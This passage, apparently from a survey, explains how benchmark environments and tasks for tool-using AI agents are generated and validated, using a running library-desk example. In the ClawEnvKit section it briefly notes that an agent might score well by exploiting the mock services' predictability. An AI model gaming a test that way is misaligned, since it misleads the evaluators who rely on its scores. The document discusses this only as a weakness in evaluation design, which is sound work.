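A mock service is a small program that imitates a real one, such as an email account with invented messages in it. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses mock services to test OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which work with a person's mail, calendar and files. A user requests tasks in plain language, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A language model breaks the request into actions, objects and constraints, and a second step writes the task, the starting data and the scoring rules. A third step checks that nothing in the request was left out. If the request needs a service that doesn't exist yet, ClawEnvKit designs one, builds a server for it, tests it and asks the user to confirm. The services also return errors on a quarter of calls to test whether the agent recovers.

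Li and colleagues produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. Most of them are new requests and records for the same 15 services, so they offer much less variety than 1,040 unrelated environments would. Li and colleagues also estimate that their method is 13,800 times cheaper than human work, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate that a person needs about two hours per environment. That ratio implies that a handmade environment costs about $1,060, or $530 an hour. At $50 an hour, the saving would still be very large, at about 1,300 times.

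The evidence on quality is weaker. A language model rated the generated tasks slightly more coherent than those in Claw-Eval, a set written by people (0.59 against 0.51), but Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model being unable to read Claw-Eval's scoring code. They also acknowledge that mock services lack the login steps, usage limits and changing formats of real ones, and that an agent might do well by exploiting the mock services' predictability.

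Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, tried to make environments more realistic by copying existing websites. They gave screenshots of a site to a coding agent running GPT-5.2, which wrote the pages, the server and the database, then clicked through the copy in a browser and fixed what didn't work. It also wrote scripts to start and reset the site, and a code library that lets a verifier query the database directly. A copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including the tasks.

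Four graduate students, working in pairs, checked a sample of 30 copied sites and gave them 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. The students judged that 90% of the tasks could be carried out as described. The sample excluded the 39 of 136 sites that the coding agent failed to copy, often because it left out the scripts that start the server. Sites that depend on video or large documents are hard to copy without placeholders.

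The most realistic option is to run real software, as OpenComputer does with desktop applications. Nobody has to write the application, and its quirks are genuine. Resetting it is harder because its state may be spread over files, settings and open windows, so the safest way is to restore a saved image of the whole machine. The tester also has to keep the software at the same version, because an update could move a button between one agent's test and the next. It is also hard to change how a commercial spreadsheet works, whereas the builder of a simulated library can raise the loan limit to three by editing one line.

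| Route | Realism | Control | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written from nothing | Plausible, but with no real service to compare it with | The builder can change any rule, tool or record | High, once the code is right |
| Tools answered by a language model | Plausible responses, some of them wrong | New tools are easy to add, but exact rules are hard to enforce | Low, since the same call may get different answers |
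| Mock services | Familiar functions without the complications of real services | High, including errors on demand | High, if the errors come in the same places each time |
| Copied websites | Real layouts and functions with invented data | High, since the builder has the code and the database | High, if a reset restores the same data |
| Real desktop software | Highest | Limited to what the software allows | High only with a fixed version and a full restore |

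Realistic environments can also be less novel, because a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about any website worth copying and any popular desktop program. A less realistic environment may be a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar tools.

### Testing that an environment runs

Generated code needs testing so that its bugs aren't mistaken for an agent's failures. Shen and colleagues checked the syntax, called the tools and looked for inconsistencies in the state. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes its tool tests in more detail. Its tasks span several services, such as booking a flight, a hotel and then a restaurant near the hotel, so one faulty tool can spoil many steps of work.

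For a tool that reads data, Yu and colleagues check that it returns the right information and leaves the data unchanged. For a tool that creates, updates or deletes data, they check that the intended change happens and then confirm it with a separate query. They also try invalid input and conflicting operations. A coding agent repairs any tool that fails, and the tests start again. The environment is complete only when every tool the task needs has passed.

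At the library, a full set of tests would go like this:

1. Load the environment with its starting data.
2. Call each of the five tools with valid input and check the answer.
3. Save a copy of the database, call `list_loans(M1)`, and confirm that nothing in the database has changed.
4. Call `return_book(B1)` and confirm that Ana's loan has gone, *Dracula* is on the shelf, and every other record is as it was.
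5. Try to lend a copy that doesn't exist, or one that is already out, and confirm that the tool returns a clear error and changes nothing.
6. Reset, and compare the whole database with the saved copy.

The fourth test goes slightly further than the procedure Yu and colleagues describe. Querying Ana's loans would confirm that *Dracula* has gone from her list, but would not show if a faulty tool had also deleted Ben's loans. Comparing the whole database before and after would show both changes.

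Castellani and colleagues separately test the two kinds of invalid input. Some calls lack an argument or have one of the wrong type, which a program can detect from the schema alone. Others are well formed but make no sense, such as a request to update two fields of a patient's insurance record that supplies only one new value. Catching these requires a check in the tool's own code, which the model may have omitted when writing it.

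Checking the syntax is not enough, as this version of `return_book` shows:

```python
def return_book(self, copy_id):
    self.loans.pop(copy_id)
    self.copies[copy_id]["status"] == "on shelf"
    return {"returned": copy_id}
```

The third line has two equals signs where it needs one. In Python, a single equals sign sets a value and a double one only compares values, so the line checks whether the book is on the shelf and does nothing with the answer. The code is valid, the environment loads, and a call to return *Dracula* reports success. The state check then shows that nobody has *Dracula* on loan, but the book's status is still "on loan". An agent could handle Ana's request correctly and still fail, because the verifier checks that *Dracula* is on the shelf. The function would also crash if asked to return a book that was not on loan, which the invalid-input test would reveal.

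The fault is harder to spot if the target state comes from running the reference solution. The reference solution calls the same broken tool, so the target contains the same wrong status, and every correct attempt at Ana's task matches it. Nobody would notice until another member asked to borrow *Dracula* and was refused. The expected result of a tool test should therefore come from the desk's rules, not the tool's own output.

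In the human check of the copied websites, the automatic verdict on an attempt was right for only 76% of the tasks, and Chae and colleagues traced the most common errors to resets. Each site held randomly generated data, and some resets changed it because they did not keep the random seed. For example, one task asks for the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and the stored answer is Reed-Hill Apartments. If a reset changes the listings, another apartment may be cheapest, and an agent that correctly names it will fail. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the program that produced the stored answer reliably exposes the problem.

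Services that pass all their own tests can still hold conflicting data. Yu and colleagues give the example of a hotel with one address in the booking service and another in the map service, so that an agent looking for a nearby restaurant would get a different answer depending on which address it used. They therefore align the records for each task before running it. They sampled 100 finished tasks, and every reference solution ran and passed its checks. For some of these tasks, they reset all the services, ran the solution again and got the same results.

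Some faults will get past any set of tests, so it helps to plan for them. In Agent World Model, the verifier can return "environment error" as a separate verdict, so a broken tool need not count as the agent's failure. OmniaBench allows up to 20 retries per attempt when a tool fails unexpectedly. A tester can use records of these errors to find the faulty tools, repair them and rerun every agent that used them.

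## Generating tasks from templates and tool sequences

A working library desk still needs members with requests. Template-based generators start with a situation, such as a member at her borrowing limit who wants another book, and work out which tools the agent will need. Many recent generators choose a series of tools first, then invent a member whose request calls for them.

### Filling the blanks in a template

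The builder can turn Ana's task into a template by replacing the names and titles with blanks, which a program then fills from lists. With 50 members and 200 titles, the program could produce 10,000 tasks, all with the same tool sequence. It can't fill each blank independently, though, because it might have Ana ask for *Middlemarch*, which she already has.

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to test agents that work by typing commands. The agents handle email, calendars, task boards and files, and the templates have blanks for details such as cities, recipients, topics and due dates. A program fills in the blanks, sets up the starting state, writes the instruction, runs the intended commands to record a reference solution, and writes the checks. Each task therefore has the same parts as John Smith's phone problem, and those parts are consistent with each other as long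 as the template is correct.

Many of the 17 scenarios begin with work that someone has left half finished or done wrongly. In one task, the next step for a release in Seattle is out of date, and the agent must retire it, create the correct one and add a matching meeting to the calendar. In another, a release in New York is nearly ready, and the agent must write a missing handoff file and email a recap without recreating the task and meeting that already exist.

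Lai and colleagues generated 362 tasks and in May 2026 published scores for seven models, all since superseded. Strict accuracy, which requires every check on a task to pass, ranged from 35.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores varied much more between scenarios. Most models scored 90% to 100% when the work was already done and they only had to leave it alone. The best model scored 17.4% when it had to replace something wrong, as in the Seattle task, and several scored zero. Scores on resuming interrupted work, as in the New York task, ranged from 17% to 90%, depending largely on whether the model checked what already existed before creating anything.

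The overall score therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as in OmniaBench, and ClawForge lets the tester set how many come from each scenario. The 362 tasks include about 21 for each scenario, which differ mainly in their details, so they give less evidence about office work in general than their number suggests. For a claim about new kinds of work, the sample size is closer to 17, the number of scenarios.

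Templates give the tester tight control over what each task is about, but someone has to write each template, and a mistake in one affects every task made from it. Lai and colleagues suggest future research on reducing this manual work.

### Walking a graph of tools

A program can find tool sequences itself if it is given a tool graph, which shows which tools can follow which. Each tool is a point, with arrows to the tools that can follow it. For example, an arrow from `list_loans` to `return_book` means that `return_book` can use a copy number that `list_loans` supplies.

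In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built such graphs from more than 30,000 tools to train a family of models called AgentScaler. They converted each tool's parameters into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and linked two tools if their vectors were similar enough. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tools into more than 1,000 domains. Tools with similar parameters don't always depend on each other. For example, `return_book` and `lend_book` both take a copy number, but neither supplies it to the other. A language model therefore examined every pair of tools within each domain to make the links more accurate.

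To make a task, the program starts at a random tool and follows the arrows until it reaches a set number of steps or a tool with no arrows leading out. At each step it generates the arguments and runs the call on the database. The finished sequence of calls provides a reference solution that is known to run, along with the final state of the database. Fang and colleagues then turn the sequence into an overall goal for a simulated user. The conversational tasks in OmniaBench come from a graph of this kind.

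At the library, a walk might go from `find_member` to `list_loans` to `return_book`, which suits a member who wants to return a book. A simple walk fits borrowing less well, because it follows a single chain of calls, and `lend_book` needs a member number from one call and a copy number from another.

Random walks also tend to produce easy tasks. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* that the walks drift towards simple tools, which dominate most tool sets. Their generator picks anchor tools, which are hard to use or have many links, and plans each walk to pass through them. A language model then turns the resulting chain into a story with a single purpose.

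The links themselves may be wrong if they rest on a language model's opinion of which tools go together. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, published in November, took their links from more than 200,000 records of agents using tools, and applied fixed rules to each pair of neighbouring calls:

- A data link means that the later call used a value from the earlier call's output.
- A state link means that the earlier call changed an object and the later one read or changed the same object.
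- A retry link means that a call failed and the agent succeeded with a different tool.

State links matter for tasks like Ana's. `return_book` passes nothing to `lend_book`, but it changes her list of loans, and she can't borrow *Emma* until that has happened. About a quarter of the links in the graph were state links.

Each link's weight is the share of the time that one call directly followed the other in the records. At each step of the walk, the program picks from the calls whose inputs are available, with probability proportional to these weights. If a call fails, the program restores the previous state and tries another. A language model then writes the request from the finished chain without naming the tools or their order. The task is kept only if the chain runs again from the start and passes all its checks.

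Dong and colleagues tested these choices by training the same model on tasks from different versions of the generator. Using links judged by a language model lowered the average score on five benchmarks by about 7 points, and ignoring the weights lowered it by about 5. This is indirect evidence, because tasks that are good for training may not make a good test. They also used the method to make harder versions of two existing benchmarks, with 300 and 98 tasks. Three experts reviewed each candidate task, and at least two had to approve it.

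The method has two drawbacks as a test of generalisation. A newly invented library has no usage records to learn from, and a walk that favours common transitions tends to produce the tool combinations that agents already use most.

### Matching inputs and outputs by type

Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, used types to decide which tools fit together, so they needed neither records nor a judge. Their generator, RandomWorld, gives every input and output a type. Its 73 basic types, which include film titles, hotel ratings and prices, are much narrower than the usual "text" or "number". Some are subtypes of others. For example, an actor's name is a kind of person's name, so a tool that accepts any person's name will accept an actor's.

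RandomWorld also generates its tools. It picks input and output types at random and prompts a language model to describe what a tool with those types might do. The model also rates each candidate for realism, and about 89% failed. Each remaining tool returns a random value of the right type when an agent calls it, and returns the same value if the agent repeats the call.

The generator then builds a task as follows:

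1. Choose the types of information that the user will supply, and the number of calls.
2. Pick a tool whose inputs are all available, and add its outputs to what is available.
3. Repeat until the chain is long enough. The output of the last call is the answer the agent must find.
4. Remove every call whose output does not contribute, directly or through other calls, to that answer. If any have gone, add new calls and check again.
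5. Fill in actual values, and have a language model write a request that would lead to these calls.

This can produce chains that branch and join, which a simple walk can't. In one example, the agent must find the combined price of two items in a shopping cart by looking up each item and its lowest price, then adding the two prices. The model that writes the request receives placeholders instead of the tools' outputs, so it can't reveal an answer.

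Some requests are too vague to act on, such as "perform a series of arithmetic operations". To filter these out, RandomWorld has a language model attempt each task and discards the task if the model fails. The model gets extra help, including a list of only the tools it needs, in the order the solution uses them. About 60% of tasks passed. Sullivan and colleagues produced 12,000 training tasks for a total of about $150. They point out that the check can't distinguish a vague request from a clear one that is too hard for the model, so it may remove the most difficult tasks. This matters more in a test than in training, because the removed tasks may be the ones that would separate the best agents.

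Types can rule out most tool sequences. In the library example, suppose the builder gives different types to a copy on the shelf, which `find_book` returns and `lend_book` requires, and a copy on loan, which `list_loans` returns and `return_book` requires. Both `list_loans` and `lend_book` need a member number from `find_member`. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to choose four different tools in order, and only nine of them give every tool the inputs it needs.

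| | Tool sequence | Possible request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_member`, `find_book`, `list_loans`, `lend_book` | Borrow a book |
| 2 | `find_member`, `list_loans`, `find_book`, `lend_book` | Borrow a book |
| 3 | `find_book`, `find_member`, `list_loans`, `lend_book` | Borrow a book |
| 4 | `find_member`, `find_book`, `lend_book`, `list_loans` | Borrow a book, but the agent checks the limit too late |
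| 5 | `find_book`, `find_member`, `lend_book`, `list_loans` | Borrow a book, but the agent checks the limit too late |
| 6 | `find_book`, `find_member`, `list_loans`, `return_book` | Ask if a book is in, then return another |
| 7 | `find_member`, `list_loans`, `return_book`, `find_book` | Return a book, then ask if another is in |
| 8 | `find_member`, `find_book`, `list_loans`, `return_book` | None that makes sense |
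| 9 | `find_member`, `list_loans`, `find_book`, `return_book` | None that makes sense |

Sequences 1 to 3 are the same request with the lookups in a different order. Sequences 4 and 5 are wrong if the two-book limit appears only in the written policy, because the agent lends the book before checking how many the member has. In sequences 8 and 9, the agent interrupts a return to look for a different book, then does nothing with that book. A language model could invent a reason for this, but no ordinary request would need it. The nine sequences therefore amount to about three sensible requests.

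Ana's task needs all five tools, which can also be arranged in 120 ways, and again nine respect the types. But in five of those nine, the agent lends *Emma* before it takes back *Dracula*, which puts Ana over her limit. Types can't rule this out, because the limit depends on the state of her account and not on the data passed between calls.

RandomWorld's fourth step would cause an even bigger problem here. `lend_book` uses no output from `list_loans` or `return_book`, so the generator would remove both calls, leave Ana with three books and treat the task as complete. The step works for RandomWorld's own tasks, where the goal is to find a value. At a desk with rules, however, some of the most important calls are checks whose results the agent uses only to decide what to do.

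### Learning which sequences are plausible

Keren and colleagues call their method TASTE. It learns from examples which tools can sensibly follow each other. Its sampler is a trigram model, which chooses each tool by looking at the two before it. The sampler keeps two tables of counts, one from sequences that a language model has judged plausible and one from those it has judged implausible. For a tool t after a pair of tools c, the score from the plausible table is

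S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁺(c) + Nλ₀),

where C⁺(c, t) is the number of times t followed c, C⁺(c) is the number of times any tool did, and N is the number of tools. The small constant λ₀, set at 0.1, prevents a score of zero for a combination that has not come up yet. S⁻ is the same score from the implausible table. The probability of choosing t is then

P(t | c) ∝ [S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ]^T,

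where λ, set at 1, controls how much the implausible examples count, and T controls how strongly the sampler favours the best-supported tools. In words, a tool is likely if it has often come next in plausible sequences and seldom in implausible ones.

Suppose the library's sampler has chosen `find_member` and `list_loans`. In the plausible sequences so far, `return_book` came next eight times and `lend_book` once. In the implausible ones, most of which included an attempt to lend a book that nobody had looked up, `return_book` came next once and `lend_book` eight times. The ratio is 8.1/1.1, or about 7.4, for `return_book` and 1.1/8.1, or about 0.14, for `lend_book`. The other three tools have never come up at this point, so each has a ratio of 1. If T is 1, the sampler picks `return_book` 70% of the time, `lend_book` 1.3% of the time and each untried tool 9.5% of the time. If T is 3, it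 picks `return_book` 99% of the time. Keren and colleagues start T at 3 and let it fall towards 1, so the sampler explores more as its evidence grows.

The sampler starts with the sequences from the original benchmark, then tries 3,000 times to generate new ones. Gemini 3 Flash judges each new sequence against the desk's policy. For instance, it should reject a sequence that cancels a reservation without looking it up, or that continues after handing the customer to a human. If a sequence is plausible, all its trigrams go into the plausible table. If it is implausible, only the trigrams that end at a faulty step go into the implausible table, so its other trigrams aren't marked implausible.

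In the airline domain, the judge, a language model, accepted 6.7% of sequences made by picking tools at random. Starting from the original tasks without further training raised this to 16.7%, and the full method raised it to 86.7%. Because the sampler had trained on the same kind of approval, these rates show that it learned what the judge accepts, which is only a rough proxy for what customers might ask.

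The trained sampler then produces 2,000 different sequences for each desk, and the K-medoids clustering algorithm selects as many as the benchmark needs. It divides the sequences into groups and picks the medoid of each, which is the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. This favours typical sequences over unusual ones. If the judge rejects a medoid, the next closest member of its group replaces it.

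The distance between two sequences is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions of tools needed to turn one into the other. In ordinary edit distance, each change counts as 1. Keren and colleagues found that this grouped together sequences with quite different purposes, so they gave some substitutions a lower weight. Swapping two tools of the same type, meaning that both read data or both change it, counts as 0.33 if their names begin with the same word and 0.66 if they don't. Any other change still counts as 1.

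At the library, swapping `find_member` for `find_book` would add 0.33 to the distance, and swapping `lend_book` for `return_book` would add 0.66. Turning a simple loan (`find_member`, `find_book`, `lend_book`) into a simple return (`find_member`, `list_loans`, `return_book`) takes two swaps of 0.66 each, for a distance of 1.32. Sequences 1 and 2 in the table are also 1.32 apart, although they serve the same request, so the measure gives a harmless change of order the same distance as a change of purpose.

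### Turning a sequence into a task and testing it

For each selected sequence, a language model invents a scenario and writes the customer's instruction in plain, step-by-step detail. A second model call creates the database records. After some automatic checks, including a run of the reference solution, an agent attempts the task in conversation with a simulated customer. The agent gets the reference solution's calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some arguments missing. In the published settings, each call loses 30% of its arguments, rounded up. For Ana's task, the hints might include `return_book(copy=????)` and `lend_book(member=M1, copy=????)`. The agent would still have to find out which book to take back, and when.

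The hints are a compromise between giving the agent the full solution and giving it no help. An agent that had the full solution could copy the calls without talking to the customer, so it would succeed even if the instruction left out something essential. If it had no help, it might fail a good task just because the task is hard.

Keren and colleagues tested this check on original τ²-bench tasks that other researchers had since reviewed. They counted a task as valid if the reviewers left it unchanged and invalid if the reviewers changed an action or substantially rewrote the instruction. By this measure, eight of the 50 airline tasks and nine of the 86 retail tasks were invalid.

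| | Precision: share of accepted tasks that were valid | Recall: share of valid tasks that the check accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Retail | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The check therefore rejects between a sixth and a quarter of good tasks, which matters little when a generator can make more. Its high precision depends on how many of the tasks were invalid to begin with. The retail figures imply that the check accepted about 64 of the 77 valid tasks and two of the nine invalid ones. If half of the tasks had been invalid, the same acceptance rates would have given a precision of about 79%. Newly generated tasks may well contain more faults than a published benchmark does. It is somewhat reassuring that Keren and colleagues later examined by hand the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved, and judged all of them valid.

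The last stage makes the tasks harder by adding the misleading records and less helpful customers described earlier. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725. Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per desk, and writing, hardening and checking cost about $2.50 per task.

### Measuring coverage

A set of tasks has good coverage if it exercises many of the possible tool sequences. One measure of coverage is the type-token ratio, borrowed from the study of vocabulary. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Here the "words" are short runs of tools.

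For example, Ana's tool sequence contains four pairs of neighbouring tools. Ben's sequence is the same, so their two tasks contain eight pairs but only four distinct ones, for a ratio of 0.5. If Ben only wanted to return a book, his sequence would be `find_member`, `list_loans`, `return_book`. The two tasks would then contain six pairs, five of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.83. Keren and colleagues average this ratio over runs of two to six tools. They also report the average weighted edit distance between the sequences in a set.

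| | Average calls, old and new | Different sequences, old and new | Type-token ratio, old and new | Average edit distance, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 2.8, 11.4 | 30, 50 | 0.37, 0.78 | 3.8, 8.4 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 4.8, 10.7 | 75, 114 | 0.39, 0.65 | 4.9, 7.1 |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 4.5, 6.5 | 94, 114 | 0.38, 0.71 | 4.3, 5.5 |

The telecom figures count only calls that change something. At the airline desk, the type-token ratio rose by 111% and the edit distance by 124%. The agent also used the available tools more evenly.

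The increase in edit distance partly reflects longer sequences, which have more room to differ. At the airline desk, the average distance fell from 1.3 times the average length in the old set to 0.7 times in the new one, and this ratio fell at the other desks too. The type-token ratio is stronger evidence of variety, since it normally falls as a set grows. In the retail tasks, the number of different tool pairs nearly doubled, from 65 to 127, but the ratio for pairs fell from 0.15 to 0.12 because the total number of pairs grew faster. The ratio rose for longer runs of tools, which repeated much less often than before.

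For a fairer comparison, Keren and colleagues asked a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, to write 100 airline sequences directly, and compared them with 100 sequences of the same lengths from their sampler. The sampler produced 68 different sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56, with type-token ratios of 0.84 and 0.49 respectively. The edit distances were close, at 3.51 and 3.34, and GPT-6 Luna used the tools slightly more evenly, so the sampler's main advantage was in how it combined tools. Nobody checked how many sequences from either source were plausible, which matters because tools picked at random would also score well for variety.

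A reference solution can also be longer than the task requires, so Keren and colleagues repeated the measurement on the shortest successful attempt at each task, or on the reference solution if no attempt had succeeded. The type-token ratio was still much higher for the new airline tasks, at 0.80 against 0.43, so most of the extra variety appeared in what agents did.

### Request first or sequence first

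The usual way to make a task is to write the request first and then work out the tool calls. Without constraints, however, language models tend to write easy requests. Shi and colleagues examined three large training sets: ToolLLM, which uses real online services, and two written entirely by language models, ToolACE and part of Nvidia's Nemotron data. They report that over 90% of the samples involved only simple information retrieval or sequences of calls that did not depend on each other. The average ToolACE conversation had 1.74 calls and 0.08 dependencies between them, so at most about 8% of conversations contained a dependency.

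The phrase "did not depend on each other" slightly overstates the result, because the 90% includes chains with a dependency length of up to two. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did the labelling, though it agreed with at least one of two human experts on 97% or more of a sample of 200. The three sets were for training, so the figure may not hold for benchmarks. The most telling result is that ToolLLM's tools could have supported much longer chains than its tasks used, so the tasks were easy because of how they were generated, not because suitable tools were lacking.

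Sullivan and colleagues similarly argue that choosing the sequence first produces more complex tasks than a language model would generate by itself. Their evidence is mixed. They compared a small model trained on RandomWorld with Hammer2.0-7B, a version of the same model trained on tasks whose requests were written first. On a benchmark of chained calls, the RandomWorld model scored 0.96 for choosing the right functions, against 0.61 for Hammer2.0-7B. But it got the final answer right slightly less often, on 32% of tasks against 34%. The two training sets also differed in much more than the order of generation.

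Starting with the tool sequence gives the test a reference solution before the request is written, and the generator can run that solution to get the target state. When the request comes first, someone has to work out the correct calls afterwards, and a mistake in them makes the answer key wrong.

Some requests written to fit a tool sequence are contrived. In one of TASTE's retail tasks, the sequence calls for the list of product categories three times. Before the hardening stage, the customer's instructions were to ask for the list, ask again to make sure nothing was missed, and then ask a third time, claiming to have closed it by accident. The customer repeats the request only to justify the tool sequence. The repetition also tests little, because looking at a list changes nothing in the database, and an agent that skipped the third request could still reach the right final state. Fang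 and colleagues see a risk of artificial conversations whether the request or the tool sequence comes first, so starting with the request doesn't guarantee realism.

The better choice depends on what the tester wants to know. At a real library, most requests might be to borrow or return a single book. To predict how often the agent will succeed there, the tester needs requests in roughly those proportions, and a set chosen for variety will give far too much weight to rare combinations. To test a claim that the agent can handle any request at the desk, the tester needs those rare combinations. Choosing the sequence first also lets the tester decide exactly which sequences to hold out. For example, a developer could train the library agent on every plausible sequence except those where a return comes before a loan, and the tester could then generate tasks from only the excluded sequences. If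 the requests were written first, the tester would have to produce many and hope that enough of them needed a return before a loan.

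## Making sure each task can be solved

Running the reference solution confirms that its calls work, but an agent may still have no way to tell which calls to make. For example, if nothing in the request, the policy or the tools' output shows which book Ana wants to return, even a perfect agent may fail, and the tester may mistake this for a failure to generalise.

### Three conditions

A task is fair only if it meets three conditions:

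- The reference solution runs, and the verifier accepts the result.
- The agent can find all the information it needs.
- The request allows no second outcome that is equally defensible but that the verifier rejects.

One change to the library is enough to break any of them.

| Condition | Change to the library | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution runs | Neither of Ana's books is overdue | The generator looks for an overdue copy to put into `return_book`, finds none, and stops with an error |
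| The agent can find the information | *Dracula* is overdue, but no tool reveals the date or the status of a loan | The reference solution still runs, because it already contains copy number B1, but the agent has to guess |
| Only one outcome is defensible | Both books are overdue | The reference solution returns *Dracula*, so an agent that returns *Middlemarch* fails, although it did what Ana asked |

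If the agent asks Ana which book she means when the date is missing or both books are overdue, the user simulator would have to invent an answer. It is given only Ana's instruction, which mentions just "the book that is overdue".

*FACET* (2026), which describes a generator of command-line tasks, puts the condition on the reference solution into a formula. The generator accepts a task when

B(E) ∧ ¬V(e₀) ∧ (e_T ≠ ⊥) ∧ V(e_T).

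In words, the environment E builds, the verifier V rejects the starting state e₀, the reference solution runs without failing (⊥ stands for failure), and V accepts the final state e_T. Checking the starting state catches tasks that are complete before the agent acts. Ana's task would pass all four checks even if the date were hidden or both books were overdue, because those faults affect what the agent knows, not whether the calls run.

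Both faults occur in published benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 731 programming tasks in which an agent changes a real project's code and hidden tests mark the result. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. One task told the agent to fall back on the name of an app's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

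*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench had a second defensible outcome. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin. It doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents made both changes and others refused, but the answer key accepted only one outcome.

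Three models, all since superseded, succeeded in 37% of their attempts at these seven tasks and 51% at the rest. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the three on the other tasks, but its rate was 32 percentage points lower on these seven, while the rates for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 were each about five points lower. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were merely harder, the strongest model's rate should have fallen the least. Seven tasks are too few to settle whether they were merely harder, but all 12 attempts at one of them failed.

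The retail policy has gaps too, but they did no harm because the tools cover them. For instance, once an agent has modified an order, the tools reject any further change, so agents never have to decide whether one is allowed. In the airline tasks, the agent has to enforce more of the rules itself. This is a reason to put a rule in the code when the written version is unclear.

The τ³-bench release revised all seven airline tasks by changing their instructions or answers, but it did not change the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same unclear policy clause now have opposite answers. This kind of repair does not help a generator, because the next batch of tasks will depend on the same clause. It is better to add a sentence to the policy to clarify it.

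### Settling the solution first

Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, describe a pipeline, built at Amazon, that works out what would solve a task before it creates any data. Unlike the generators that begin with a tool sequence, it does not fix the order of the calls. It specifies which facts lead to the answer, and the agent can find them by any route. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a setting, a user and a level of difficulty.
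2. Write a blueprint that lists the records leading to the answer, what the environment must contain and how to recognise a correct result. The blueprint also lists distractors, which are records or resources that could mislead an agent that doesn't check carefully.
3. Write the user's request, leaving out some of the relevant facts. Note each omitted fact and the record where the agent can find it.
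4. Check that the tools can reach every one of those records.
5. Create the data, then carry out the solution on it to calculate the correct answer.
6. Check that the distractors don't affect the answer and that no other outcome is equally defensible. Repair any part that fails and build it again.

In the main example, Marcus Caldwell buys metals and components for a manufacturer. Last week's report suggested that the company's Asia-Pacific vendors were doing fine, and he asks whether they are really hitting the mark this quarter. The agent has a log of 800 deliveries and a table of 200 policies. It must work out that "this quarter" means the third quarter of 2026, pick out the Asia-Pacific metals deliveries, and find which of the log's 13 columns shows whether a delivery was on time. Of the 96 deliveries that match, 78 (81.25%) were on time. The policy table gives a target of 90%, so the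 vendors are falling short.

An agent can get this wrong in several ways. The log shows 50 rows at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page misses 46 of the deliveries. Eight other deliveries are labelled Asia-Pacific but belong to vendors that moved to another region during the quarter, and 12 have a category name no longer in use. Another policy sets a target of 85%, but for a different measure. An agent that used this target would still conclude that the vendors are falling short, so the verifier checks the rate and the target as well as the conclusion.

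The pipeline requires the request and the environment together to contain enough information to satisfy the verifier. The request can leave out the 90% target because the agent can look it up. Calculating the answer from the finished data also prevents a common fault, in which a language model invents records and an answer that don't match.

Even so, the example may break the rule. The correct answer covers only metals vendors, because those are the ones Marcus manages. His request doesn't mention metals, and the agents in Noronha and colleagues' experiments did not receive the user description. Unless something in the environment shows what he buys, the rate for all Asia-Pacific vendors would be an equally good answer.

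A second example has a clearer error. A school psychologist asks which elementary schools are below the district's target of completing 85% of evaluations on time, and by how much. The record for Lincoln Heights shows 20 of 24 evaluations completed on time, which is 83.3%, but its percentage column shows 84.6%. The answer key uses that column, so it gives a shortfall of 0.4 points. An agent that recalculated the percentage would report 1.7 points and fail, because the verifier allows a difference of only 0.5 points. Carrying out the solution on the finished data doesn't reveal the error if the solution reads the same faulty column.

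### Difficulty settings and repair in AutoGym

Noronha and colleagues generated 350 office tasks at each of two difficulty settings. Both sets used the same seven tools for reading documents and spreadsheets, looking up contacts and tracking tasks.

| | Easier setting (C1) | Harder setting (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the main task is a single lookup | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that it involves several steps, conditions or items | 30% | 40% |
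| Chance that it compares or combines several results | 20% | 50% |
| Obfuscation, from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Distractors per task | 3 to 5 | 3 to 10 |

Obfuscation controls how much the request leaves out. At 0.2, a user at a nursing school asks about attrition in a named group of students before a follow-up by the school's accreditor. At 0.9, the user asks only whether the school is ready for the follow-up. The intended answer still concerns attrition, but "ready" could just as well refer to staffing or paperwork. High obfuscation therefore makes a second defensible outcome more likely, so the request needs stricter checks.

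Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task eight times. Noronha and colleagues called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30 and easy if it was at least 0.80. At the harder setting, 57% of the 350 candidate tasks were hard at first and 30% were easy. After three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks that were still faulty, 39% of the remaining 280 were hard and 51% were easy.

The hard group fell from about 200 tasks to 109, and the easy group grew from 105 to about 143. Repair must therefore have made at least 38 tasks easy for the same model. Some repairs may have made a task clearer than it needed to be, but the pipeline does not repair a valid task just because agents fail it. Most of the change probably came from removing faults that had been mistaken for difficulty.

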